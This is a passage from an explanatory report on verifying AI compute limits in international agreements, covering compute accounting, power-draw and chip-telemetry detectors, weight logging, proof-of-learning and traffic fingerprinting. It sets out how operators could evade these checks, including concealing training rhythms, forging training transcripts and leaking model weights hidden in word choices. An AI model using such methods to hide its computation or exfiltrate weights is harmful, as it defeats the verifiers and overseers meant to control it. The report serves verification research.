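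They also suggest that the verifier could use the best utilisation that companies achieve in practice, not a theoretical maximum. The verifier could help an inefficient operator reach that level, perhaps for a fee, since the operator would save money on chips and electricity. Governments may be reluctant to improve a rival's technology this way, but the gain is limited because training runs that already reach 50% utilisation can at most double it.

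When the verifier uses electricity measurements, the agreement could instead limit how many repeated operations an operator may perform. Banning repeats entirely would make hardware FLOP and model FLOP equal and eliminate this source of error. But it would also make training considerably less efficient, so a moderate limit seems more realistic.

Some discrepancies will remain, so the parties need an agreed way to handle them. Baker and colleagues would start with a request for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those in arms control. If that didn't resolve the discrepancy, the verifier could examine the suspicious site more intensively, for example by checking a larger share of its declared work. Nuclear inspectors often respond to an unclear result by measuring the whole inventory again, but an AI verifier would have to rely on stored records and meter readings.

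An operator could also exploit this tolerance by keeping each discrepancy small enough to look like an error. To deter this, Baker and colleagues suggest imposing partial penalties for ambiguous findings, or full penalties with some probability.

### Overstating the declared work

An operator can also hide a training run by declaring real work with correct results but overstating how much computation that work took. This makes the explained side of the balance too large.

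Suppose thousands of customers ask a chatbot the same question. The company could calculate the answer once, store it, and send copies to everyone else. If it declares a full calculation for each customer, a verifier who re-runs any of them will still get the declared answer. On a cluster that spends the whole year on inference, copying 8% of the answers would free enough chip-hours for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

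Baker and colleagues list this and two related tricks, with a possible remedy for each:

| What the operator does | What the verifier can do |
|---|---|
| Declares the same or nearly the same work several times | Look for near-duplicates and allow only a few |
| Adds useless operations to the declared code but doesn't perform them | Search the code for operations that don't affect the result, and check whether the model is as good as its declared training should make it |
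| Predicts a model's answers by a cheaper method instead of running the model | Demand the intermediate results of the calculation as well as the answer |

They expect useless operations to be the hardest to deal with. Software can detect a calculation whose result nobody uses, but a skilled programmer could make the result appear to matter. Checking the model's quality helps only with training, and only roughly. A model far worse than its declared computation would suggest is suspicious, but its developers may have made poor choices.

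Rules that protect customers' privacy can create another gap. To check inference, a verifier needs stored samples of customers' requests, which may contain medical or government secrets. Baker and colleagues consider exempting customers who use little data and letting them vouch for it instead. But a small customer might not notice if an AI company used a somewhat smaller model than it declared, and the company could use the saved computation for something else.

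The verifier also has to account for non-AI work, such as physics or chemistry simulations, because it uses chip-hours on the same chips. An operator could move this work to ordinary processors, which would take it out of the balance. Otherwise, the verifier needs a separate method to check it.

Baker and colleagues think methods based on outside sensors are best suited to situations where a small amount of undeclared computation isn't a major concern. They expect this mainly in the early years of an agreement, before better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model and operators acquire more chips. A counter inside each chip could eventually reduce the error. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that H100s already have counters for the operations they perform, but that these were designed to find faults, not to resist tampering. Even a secure counter would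 record hardware FLOP, so the verifier would still have to decide how many repeats to allow.

### Adding up each cloud customer's use

Cloud companies can do a simpler kind of compute accounting because they rent out the chips and keep records of who used them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses "compute accounting" to mean estimating how much computation a customer performed, without requiring the customer's declared work to explain all of it.

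The calculation starts with what Heim and colleagues call a compute budget, which is the computing power a customer rented multiplied by how long it had access. The customer could use this for one large training run, many small ones or inference. The provider doesn't have to know which, because no single run can exceed the total.

Suppose a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days. The chips could perform at most about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so the provider can rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP without looking at the customer's work. Over the same period, 20,000 H100s could perform 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at their peak rate, but only 6.2 × 10²⁵ at 40% utilisation. To rule out such a run, the provider then needs measurements of how busy the chips were, or some evidence of what they were doing.

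Heim and colleagues set out which records providers already have, based partly on interviews with cloud companies:

| Record | Whether providers collect it | Whether customers can falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Type of hardware and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | They can alter their work to change it, probably at some cost in speed |
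| How busy each chip is | Some do | They can alter their work to change it, probably at some cost in speed |
| Code and data | No, by design | Not applicable |

The billing records are the most useful of these for a first estimate. They are hard for a customer to change, and the provider can use the number of chips and hours they list to calculate a ceiling on the computation performed. The records contain no code or customer data, so using them is much less intrusive than checking declared work.

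Avellar and Grunewald propose using these records for regular export-control audits. Each provider would calculate the FLOP for every job, add up each customer's jobs, and check that the total is consistent with the chip-hours billed. Twice a year, the provider would send the results to BIS or an approved auditor. To limit the burden, the rule could cover only customers in high-risk countries who use more than a set number of chip-hours in a quarter. These reports would fill a gap in the American remote-access rule, which limits the capacity a customer can rent but not the total computation it uses over time.

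A customer could stay below the limit by using several providers, or several accounts with the same one, and training its model in stages. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want providers to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says provider records can be used today, but notes that they don't track use across several providers or cover companies that run their own chips.

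The method also assumes the provider is honest, which is fairly reasonable when the provider and the customer are independent companies. A provider wants to charge for every hour, and a customer will object to paying for hours it didn't use, so the bills are likely to be accurate. Neither incentive exists when a company such as Google or Meta trains models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to internal use, but the company would then be reporting on itself. Chan and colleagues think the main difficulty with such reports is sorting the computation by purpose. A company could hide a training run at that stage by listing it under another purpose.

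Between rival states, the assumption is weaker still, because a government could order its cloud companies to falsify their records. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some degree on trusting exporters or chip owners. An independent chip count would partly check the records, since the hours billed to customers, internal use and idle time should add up to the chip-hours available. But if a provider with 100,000 H100s billed its customers for 800 million chip-hours in a year, the other 76 million would be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. An inspector couldn't tell from the bills whether the provider had used those hours for training or left the chips idle.

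## Recognising training from power draw and other physical measurements

A cloud company's electricity use might show which chips were idle and which the company used for its own training, a distinction its bills can't show. Idle chips draw much less power than busy ones, and chips that train a large model together speed up and slow down in unison. Verifiers can use such patterns in compute accounting to explain individual chip-hours, or more simply to find out whether anyone is training a large model at the site.

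### The rhythm of a training run

In each round, or iteration, of a large training run, every chip first processes its share of a batch of examples. The chips then exchange results, and none can start the next iteration until the slowest has finished. This is called synchronous training, and it makes the chips' power draw rise and fall together across the whole cluster.

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled the cycle to study its effect on electricity grids. In their model, an iteration takes about a second. Calculation fills 55–80% of that time, and power drops by roughly 30% during the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes equipment to smooth these swings, describes drops of 80–95% in a fraction of a second in big clusters. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes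 Using SCADA Telemetry*, describe the exchange as a brief spike in power instead of a drop. The papers may differ because they concern different hardware. All three describe the repeating cycle that a detector needs.

The power draw of inference may fluctuate as much as that of training, but not at a steady frequency. Customers' requests arrive at irregular times and need answers of different lengths, and the servers add and remove requests at every step.

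Training also looks different from inference on a single chip, because inference has no backward step and no weight update. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found the weight update the easiest part of training to recognise. During the update the chip mostly moves data, so its power dips briefly.

### A power meter for the whole site

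In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a verifier could find the rhythm of training with a single meter on a data centre's power supply. They simulated five-minute recordings from a site where one large job uses 90% of the AI power and eight small training jobs share the rest. The detector had to tell whether the large job was training or inference.

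The beat of a real run drifts, because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every iteration for minutes or hours. The detector therefore cuts each recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then searches for a path of strong frequencies that changes only slowly from piece to piece, a technique developed for sonar:

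**score = average over the pieces of (how far the chosen frequency stands out − penalty for changing frequency)**

A drifting beat still scores highly because the path can follow it, while the irregular fluctuations of inference score poorly because no slowly changing path can follow them.

With its threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of recordings, the detector found every training run whose beat was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of those whose beat drifted most. A simpler test for one fixed frequency found 98% of the steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

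The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33% because the meter was too slow to follow a one-second cycle.

Grid operators already collect one-second readings at substations, and Chaudhary and colleagues use these to look for slower swings, lasting 10 to 30 seconds, that several data centres share. They calculate how much of the variation at all the substations follows a common pattern. If every pair of substations has the same correlation ρ, the result for N substations is:

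**synchronisation index = (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N**

The index is 0.33 for three unrelated data centres and 1 for three that move exactly together. It could help a verifier notice one training run spread over several sites. So far, Chaudhary and colleagues have tested it only on a simulated grid with three AI data centres.

Detection is harder when the operator deliberately conceals training. In the simulations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, the most successful form of concealment escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the verifier would still catch 87% of such runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In experiments with a model of only 30 million weights, the operator also needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model while concealing it. That figure could be quite different for a large model.

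### Sensors on individual chips

A sensor closer to the chip picks up much faster changes. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data. They also tested it on training concealed in four different ways. It detected at least 99% of the training for three of the methods and 48–88% for the fourth, which an additional rule raised to at least 98%. The concealment slowed training by 28–69%.

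In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson used the same kind of probe but gave the detector no examples of training. The detector learned only the patterns of the declared work, in which a small language model processed prompts, generated answers or sat idle, and it raised an alarm at anything sufficiently different. An inspector might prefer this approach because nobody has to predict what a violation will look like.

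Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current measurements on one H200 chip. One day's recordings included training episodes of 5 seconds to 4 minutes hidden within the declared inference. The detector found all 188 episodes that the recordings captured in full, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It also flagged at least 99.9% of five-second training windows across five forms of concealment.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The detector raised no false alarms during the less than half an hour of inference, but such a short test is consistent with a true rate of up to six an hour.

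The result depends on the reference, meaning the recordings of declared work that the detector learns from. If the verifier leaves out some kind of declared work, the mistake is usually obvious. In a test where the reference contained only the writing of answers, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time. But if the operator runs training while the verifier records the reference, the detector can learn to treat training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work, so the verifier has no sign that the detector has failed.

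An honest mistake can also make the detector fail without anyone noticing. In one test, the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included idle time, but those used to teach the detector the declared work did not. This set the threshold so high that the detector missed all 188 episodes. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recording and later run some known training to check that the alarm works. That training should resemble what an operator might hide, because a faulty detector may still recognise ordinary training.

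### The chip's own counters

Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic, so Rahman and Tajdari (2026) needed no extra sensors for *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They read nine such measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, in machines with up to eight chips. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest included physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

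The classifier judged 30 seconds of readings at a time and was right in 98.2% of cases. It missed 1.1% of the training and mistook 3.06% of the other work for training. When nobody was hiding anything, it was at least 99% accurate even on types of chip it hadn't learned from. It detected an average of 95.2% of training under new forms of concealment, but only 43–87% in the hardest cases. In tests of concealed training across several chips, where the traffic between chips provides further evidence, it detected at least 99.6%.

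These readings contain no code, weights or data, which makes them easier for companies to accept. But they pass through software controlled by the operator, who could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the chips' counters can't be altered, the readings are signed and the monitoring software is protected.

Energy use will probably remain useful evidence of training even if someone tries to conceal it. Training on a text takes about three times as much calculation as running the model on it, because training adds a backward step that takes about twice as much calculation as the forward step. The verifier would still need to know how much text the chips had processed, since running the model on three times as much text would take about as much calculation as training.

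### From tests to a real data centre

None of these detection studies measured a large training run at a working data centre. Kimpson, Baker and Graham based their simulated training on published measurements, but companies keep the power records of whole facilities private. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) describes a lack of open data linking AI workloads to detailed power recordings, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also notes the absence of real-world data.

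Nobody has checked the simulated inference against real recordings, so it has weaker support than the simulated training, and the false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. Some permitted work, such as testing a model on thousands of questions in bulk, makes power draw rise and fall at regular intervals. Hardware can do this too. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, the power controls created an oscillation of 0.31–0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied. A verifier would have to set the alarm threshold using recordings from the actual site, and be sure that nobody was training a large model when they were made.

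Data centres may also install equipment like that in *EasyRider* to protect the grid from sudden swings in power draw. A meter on the grid side would then record much less of the rhythm, so the verifier would need another meter between the equipment and the chips.

Training could be easier to detect on thousands of chips than on one. On a single A100, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, because the chip had no others to wait for. In a synchronised run on 10,000 chips, the rhythm changes the total power draw by 10,000 times as much as it would on one chip. If the chips' other power fluctuations are independent, they partly cancel out and grow only by a factor of 100, the square root of the number of chips. The rhythm would then stand out about 100 times more clearly.

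This advantage is smaller at a site with many separate jobs. The main simulations gave one job 90% of the AI power, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 8% of a year's chip-hours on 100,000 H100s. Developers also do a lot of smaller training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the development of Olmo 3, a family of language models with up to 32 billion weights, and found that experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82% of the chip-hours. If a developer were allowed to do such work, its site would have many rhythms from legal training.

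The single-chip results may transfer less well to commercial sites. The model in Kimpson's test had 168 million weights, while a commercial site would run many larger models under constantly changing demand. Kimpson also tried detectors built from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings. The detector built from recordings of concealed training classed every recording of a model reading prompts, which is ordinary inference, as training.

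### False alarms in a year

A false-alarm rate that seems low in a short experiment can produce a very large number of false alarms at a large site. The table applies the rates for the site meter, Kimpson's current probe and the built-in counters to a site with 100,000 chips that does only permitted work all year. It assumes either one meter for the whole site or separate monitoring of every chip.

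| Method | Rate in the study | False alarms a year per meter or chip | False alarms a year at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site meter, five-minute test | 1% of recordings | about 1,050 | about 1,050 |
| Site meter, new test every day | 0.1% of tests | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Current probe on each chip | 1 in 8.8 hours | about 1,000 | about 100 million |
| Counters in each chip | 3.06% of 30-second periods | about 32,000 | about 3.2 billion |

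The five-minute test would produce about three false alarms a day. The daily test combines the evidence from 288 recordings and would produce one false alarm every two or three years. It produced three in 2,000 simulated days without a large training job, close to the intended rate of 0.1%. A verifier with 1,000 meters could expect about one false alarm a day, which seems manageable if the verifier starts by asking for an explanation.

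Inspectors couldn't follow up every alarm from an individual chip. To keep false alarms at this site below one a day, each chip would have to average no more than one in about 270 years, and 8.8 hours of testing is far too little to establish a rate that low.

But inspectors can consider the chips together, since a large training run involves thousands of them. At the false-alarm rate for the built-in counters, about 3,000 of the 100,000 chips would be giving false alarms at any moment. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days would occupy about 32,000 H100s, raising the number of alarms to more than 30,000. If false alarms occur independently, their number would normally vary by only about 50, so inspectors would easily notice the increase.

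False alarms on different chips may well not be independent. Thousands of chips at a site often run the same software, so a new but permitted way of serving customers could trigger false alarms on all of them at once. The misclassified prompt-reading shows how this could happen. A verifier would need to test the detector on every kind of work the site is allowed to do before relying on the combined count.

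### Reinforcement learning

Even a perfect detector would have trouble with reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the chips adjust the weights to make good answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference, but its purpose is to train the model.

Morrison and colleagues found that generating answers used 87% of the energy in the final training stages specific to the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model. The chips generating answers drew about 600 watts each. The chips updating the weights drew only 130–220 watts each, because they spent about 75% of the time waiting for those answers. Morrison and colleagues call the generating part "functionally identical" to large-scale inference.

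*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes three ways to organise reinforcement learning. The same chips can alternate between generating and training, or separate groups of chips can do the two tasks, either in turn or at the same time. *ReFlow* (2026) reports that developers increasingly run separate groups at the same time. A sensor on a generating chip would then correctly indicate inference at every moment, even though the chip was helping to train a model. Any training rhythm would come only from the group doing the training.

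The split between generation and training varies a lot. In tests with separate groups of chips for the two, Sharma and colleagues used 8 or 16 H100s for generation and 24 to 64 for training. Some of the difference from Olmo 3 is probably because they limited their models to shorter answers. Olmo 3's answers averaged over 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Reinforcement learning was also a small part of Olmo 3's training. The final stages for the large reasoning model took about 97,000 chip-hours, compared with 1.1 million for the base model it started from, so a verifier could still have noticed the main training run. The problem is more serious if an agreement also limits further training of existing models, as MIRI's draft treaty does, or if developers come to use most of their computation for reinforcement learning.

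An agreement would have to state whether generating answers for use in training counts towards a training threshold. If it does, the verifier has to find out whether the answers went to a customer or into training, which the power draw of the chips that produced them can't show.

### Which model, and how much computation

A steady rhythm in power draw is good evidence of synchronous training, once the verifier has ruled out other periodic workloads. But it doesn't identify the model, because the frequency depends on the model's size, the batch size, the hardware and how the developer divides the work, and many combinations of these can produce the same frequency. Two runs with the same software and different data could have almost identical power recordings, even if one trained a model to translate and the other trained it for a forbidden task.

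An alarm from the detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* establishes even less, because it indicates only that work is undeclared. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. It also went off during runs that calculated weight changes but discarded them all, so no model was trained.

Nor does power reveal the total computation with much precision. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how many undeclared operations could escape notice even with a perfect meter. Since the energy per operation varies, the verifier has to allow for the highest plausible energy use by the declared work, which leaves room for something else:

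**hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation**

The time left over on the chips sets a second limit on hidden computation, and the smaller of the two limits applies. From measurements on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues estimate that hidden computation could at worst reach 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because they measure capacity at the speed of the declared number format, and a chip can perform less precise operations faster. The 116% is a cautious upper bound, but they also found a way to hide at least 41%.

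With the most favourable restrictions, the hidden share fell to 5.9%. If the same share held for 100,000 H100s, it would be about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, more than enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. To get the share even this low, the verifier has to re-run declared work and measure its energy use, which requires a record of what the chips were supposed to have computed.

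## Recording computations and re-running samples of them

To re-run declared work, a verifier needs a record of it. AI chips don't keep one, because each job overwrites what the last one left in memory. Someone therefore has to record the work while it is running, in a form the operator can't rewrite afterwards.

Chips can log what they are doing, or separate devices can record the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Both approaches rely on hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Anyone who has a file can recalculate its hash, but nobody can feasibly work out the file from the hash or make a different file with the same hash. An operator can therefore give the verifier a hash today and keep the file secret. If the verifier asks for the file later, the operator has to produce the original, because a changed version would have a different hash.

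### Logging weights on the chip

Shavit's 2023 design starts with a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. The weights of a large model don't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds a portion, whose values change with every update. At random moments, the firmware would pause the chip, copy its portion of the weights to the operator's storage and calculate a hash of the copy. It would keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before the copy was made.

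Weights make good evidence because they result from everything that happened earlier in the run, including the data, its order and the developer's settings. Even if each weight could only be 0 or 1, a portion with a million weights would have 2 to the power of a million possible combinations, so two different runs will practically never produce the same one.

Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips or have the operator send those chips to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit expects someone with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's protections, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways a later inspection would reveal. A single chip with incriminating weights or physical damage would be enough to expose a banned run.

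Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to check each year for a 90% chance of finding one. These figures are for an operator with 100,000 H100s, each of which logs its weights every ten days on average, and for training spread over a year:

| Training beyond the limit | H100s occupied for the year | Chips to inspect in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 82 | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 314 | 771 |
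| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 4,000 | 60 |

The table counts only training beyond the limit, because weights logged earlier don't show a violation. An operator that stopped just after crossing the limit would probably escape detection, so Shavit promises detection only for runs of at least twice the permitted size. He also assumes that the chips work at their peak rate. At 40% utilisation, the same training would occupy two and a half times as many chips, so inspectors would need to check fewer.

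The firmware is harder to get right than the sampling. It has to find where in memory a program keeps its weights, which varies by program. AI chips also run other heavy calculations, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for the firmware to distinguish these from training. He concluded that some chips would have to be exempt until someone found a way. The operator could then train on the exempt chips, so the guarantee would cover only the other chips.

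An operator could also install older firmware that doesn't log anything, unless the chip blocks it. If the chip maker is helping the operator, the approved firmware might contain a hidden way to switch logging off. Scher and Thiergart still think logging weights on existing chips is worth trying, since it would add some security to records kept by the data centre.

### Training transcripts and proof-of-learning

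An inspector can't tell from one chip's hash what the run was for. The operator has to explain the hash with a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints (copies of all the weights saved at intervals during the run). Inspectors can use a genuine transcript to find out how much computation the run used and whether the data included, say, code for attacking computer systems. They can also test the finished model.

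The operator might submit a false transcript, so inspectors have to check that the declared training produces the logged weights. Repeating the entire run would take as much computation as the original. Shavit instead builds on proof-of-learning, a method Jia, Yaghini and colleagues published in 2021 to help developers prove that they had trained a model themselves.

The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training steps in between on the recorded data, and compares the result with the later checkpoint:

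**the segment passes if the distance between the repeated weights and the recorded weights is below a tolerance**

Each segment starts from its own checkpoint, so the verifier can check a segment from the middle of the run without repeating the earlier ones. The checkpoint must include the optimiser state, the running figures that many training programs use to decide how far to move each weight.

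Researchers soon found ways to forge these proofs. Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same weights, so the method has to accept small differences, and a forger can look for a fake sequence of checkpoints that stays within them. The original method also used a rule of thumb to choose which segments to check, and a forger who can predict the choice needs to do the real training only for those segments.

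Proof-of-learning was also designed to stop a weaker opponent than an AI agreement would face. That opponent is a thief who has a finished model but doesn't know how the developer trained it. An operator hiding a banned run knows the real transcript and can start from it when inventing a false one. A government might be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the training. Shavit calls the stricter proof he needs "proof-of-training-transcript" and left it as an open problem.

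He does suggest ways to make forgery harder. An operator might falsely claim that the logged weights are the random numbers from which training starts, or report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Both tricks fail if every run has to start from weights that a known program generates from a short number, because inspectors can rerun the program to check the weights.

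An agreement could also require the operator to submit hashes of its data and settings before training starts. The operator then can't invent a transcript that leads to the logged weights, because it has to commit to the data and settings before those weights exist. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because much of the data doesn't exist until the run is under way. Inspectors can also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger can't prepare for all of them.

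Later methods have mostly improved how the verifier chooses segments and reduced how much the trainer must store. In *SciCheck* (2026), the scientist training the model publishes a single hash covering all the checkpoints from one pass through the training data. A random number generated afterwards determines which segments the verifier will check. The scientist keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the others, so the disk never holds much more than one pass's worth. The verifier judges the error in a segment relative to how far the weights moved during it. This seems safer than a fixed tolerance, which could exceed the whole movement when the weights are changing slowly.

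Checkpoints that are further apart take up less storage but require the verifier to repeat more steps for each check, so *OVIG* (2026) makes the distance between them adjustable. In *SEDULity* (2025), several verifiers each check randomly chosen stages of the training. If one of them finds a dishonest stage, the others repeat it to confirm the finding. The verifiers compare hashes of the results, so even a tiny difference in the weights would make an honest stage fail.

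All three methods check declared runs. They need something like Shavit's chip logs to catch an operator that trains a second model and submits no transcript for it, because the logs would contain weights that don't match any declared run.

### A record of every update

Each checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) avoid storing most checkpoints by recording a small fingerprint of the weights at every update. Their software multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random vectors and hashes the much smaller set of numbers that results. Changing only a few weights would almost certainly change the fingerprint. To leave it unchanged, someone would have to alter many weights at once, which is easier to notice when the verifier repeats the update.

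Each record also contains hashes of the data, the optimiser state and the previous record, so nobody can add or remove an update without breaking the chain. Once the trainer has committed to a record, a number calculated from it determines whether the software will repeat that update. In the main tests, the software repeated 1% of updates. It repeats each selected update straight away on the same chips, while the earlier weights are still available.

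A single false update therefore has a 99% chance of going undetected, but the chance that 299 all go undetected is only 5%. Liu and Sharma tested the system by secretly replacing, adding or removing training data. The system detected nearly every change large enough to plant a hidden flaw in a model. They compared it with an older test, which looks for signs that a model has memorized the data it just trained on. The older test didn't reliably detect added data.

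They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, which they trained on two chips, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The overhead was lowest when chips spent time waiting for each other, because the software could copy data in the meantime. Large training runs also involve a lot of waiting, but a run on thousands of chips is so much larger than these tests that the overhead could be quite different.

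Liu and Sharma designed the system to make published research more trustworthy. Part of the checking program runs on the trainer's computers, with its code scrambled to make it hard to understand. They assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate this program. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but it is a weak basis for an agreement between states that employ professional hackers. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace the assumption, though it would be slower.

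### Recording traffic instead of trusting the chip

Because firmware and monitoring programs run on equipment that the operator controls, other researchers propose leaving the chips unchanged and recording the data passing through the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device between a cluster and the outside world. All customer requests and answers pass through it. The device sends hashes of this traffic to the verifier, while the operator stores the traffic itself.

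Later, the verifier can pick any hash, and the operator has to supply the requests and answers behind it. Trusted machines run the model on the same requests, rebuild the outgoing data and check that it has the same hash. The parties have to agree on how much traffic each hash covers. A hash for every packet of data would take the most storage, while with one hash for a whole month, the verifier would have to re-run the whole month's computations to check any of them.

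Nobody has yet built and tested the complete device, so its costs are estimates. They assume 100,000 chips of the H100's generation, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, with every token sent in its own 200-byte message:

| Record | Who stores it | Amount in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes, one per token | Verifier | 200,000 terabytes |
| Outgoing traffic | Operator | 1.26 million terabytes |

Hard drives for the operator's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre by the paper's estimate. Compression, and hashes that each cover more than one token, could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude. Storage therefore looks like a minor problem for inference.

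A more serious limitation is that the device records only what crosses the boundary. Chips inside could train a model for months and send almost nothing out. The design therefore mainly tries to make it hard to get the finished weights out. The device sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message, and overwrites parts of each packet where an operator could hide information.

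An operator could still hide information in the answers, for instance by choosing between two equally suitable words. Existing checks might allow about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the operator could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a terabyte of weights in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which the chips are fully busy with inference and the operator controls every answer.

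An operator might also use the secret model only inside the cluster. To detect this, the verifier has to combine traffic records with compute accounting, using the re-runs to estimate how many chip-hours the recorded work needed.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, fits this device into a larger system. The operator keeps a list of what each stretch of traffic contained, such as a customer's answer or a file download. When the verifier challenges a sample, the operator sends the data to isolated machines inside its data centre. The operator, the verifier and a third party each supply a set of these machines, and each set re-runs the sample. No result leaves the room unless all three sets agree.

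Re-running AI work takes fast chips, which are too complex for anyone to inspect fully. The draft's solution is to have a much simpler trusted device give the fast chip the inputs but not the recorded answer. Even a compromised chip can't fake a match with an answer it has never received, so it has to do the calculation. The simple device then compares the chip's result with the recorded answer.

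The operator fails the challenge outright if it can't produce the data behind a hash, or if the data it produces doesn't match the hash. A re-run that gives a different result is less conclusive, because the cause could be false records or a technical fault. The draft calls for an agreed procedure to find out which, but doesn't yet specify one.

Inference is much easier to record this way than training. A few hundred chips can serve customers as a self-contained group, with a recording device on their outside link. A training run may use the entire cluster, so the verifier would have to either draw the boundary around all of it or record the far heavier traffic between its chips. The author's reply to a reader of the draft suggests starting with inference and relying on tests of finished models until verification of training is ready. Recording only inference would still help enforce a ban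 on training, through compute accounting, but it wouldn't help with a cluster that is allowed to do some training, because there the verifier needs to know which training took place.

### Why repeated computations can differ

A computer that repeats a calculation with identical inputs can get a slightly different result because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

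AI chips keep more digits, but they also add up huge quantities of numbers, splitting each sum among many circuits. The order of addition can depend on the type of chip, the software, how the operator divides the model between chips and how many requests the chips process together. In inference, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. In training, each update starts from the result of the last, so the differences accumulate.

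A verifier can accept results that differ within a tolerance, as proof-of-learning does. But a tolerance wide enough for honest differences also gives a dishonest operator some freedom, which is the source of the hidden 0.1 bits per token. Shorter training segments give the differences less time to grow, so the verifier can set a tighter tolerance.

The alternative is to make the repeated calculation match exactly. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* would have operators record everything that affects the order of addition:

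- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how the work was divided between chips
- the versions of all the software
- the number of requests processed together

During inference, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes a single number. With this information, the verifier can repeat the work on the same type of chip or imitate that chip's arithmetic in software on another machine. The draft describes a proof of concept of the imitation for a model with 4 billion weights, which is not yet efficient.

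The operator also has to avoid programs in which the order of calculations depends on which circuit finishes first, because recording the settings isn't enough to reproduce that order. One reader of the draft doubted this was practical because a single unpredictable component in the software makes an exact match impossible, and any update could introduce one. The author replied that common inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek has made the inference code for its V4 model fully repeatable. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training.

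Liu and Sharma's results partly answer the reader's objection, because their system repeats training updates from a sealed copy of the program. Saved checkpoints largely solve the other problem the reader raised, that training can't be spot-checked with little computation because every step depends on the one before. It remains uncertain whether a developer could keep a run on tens of thousands of chips exactly repeatable for months without slowing it down much.

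### How many samples are enough

If a certain share of the records are bad and the verifier picks records at random, the chance of finding at least one bad record is:

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of bad records)^(number of samples)**

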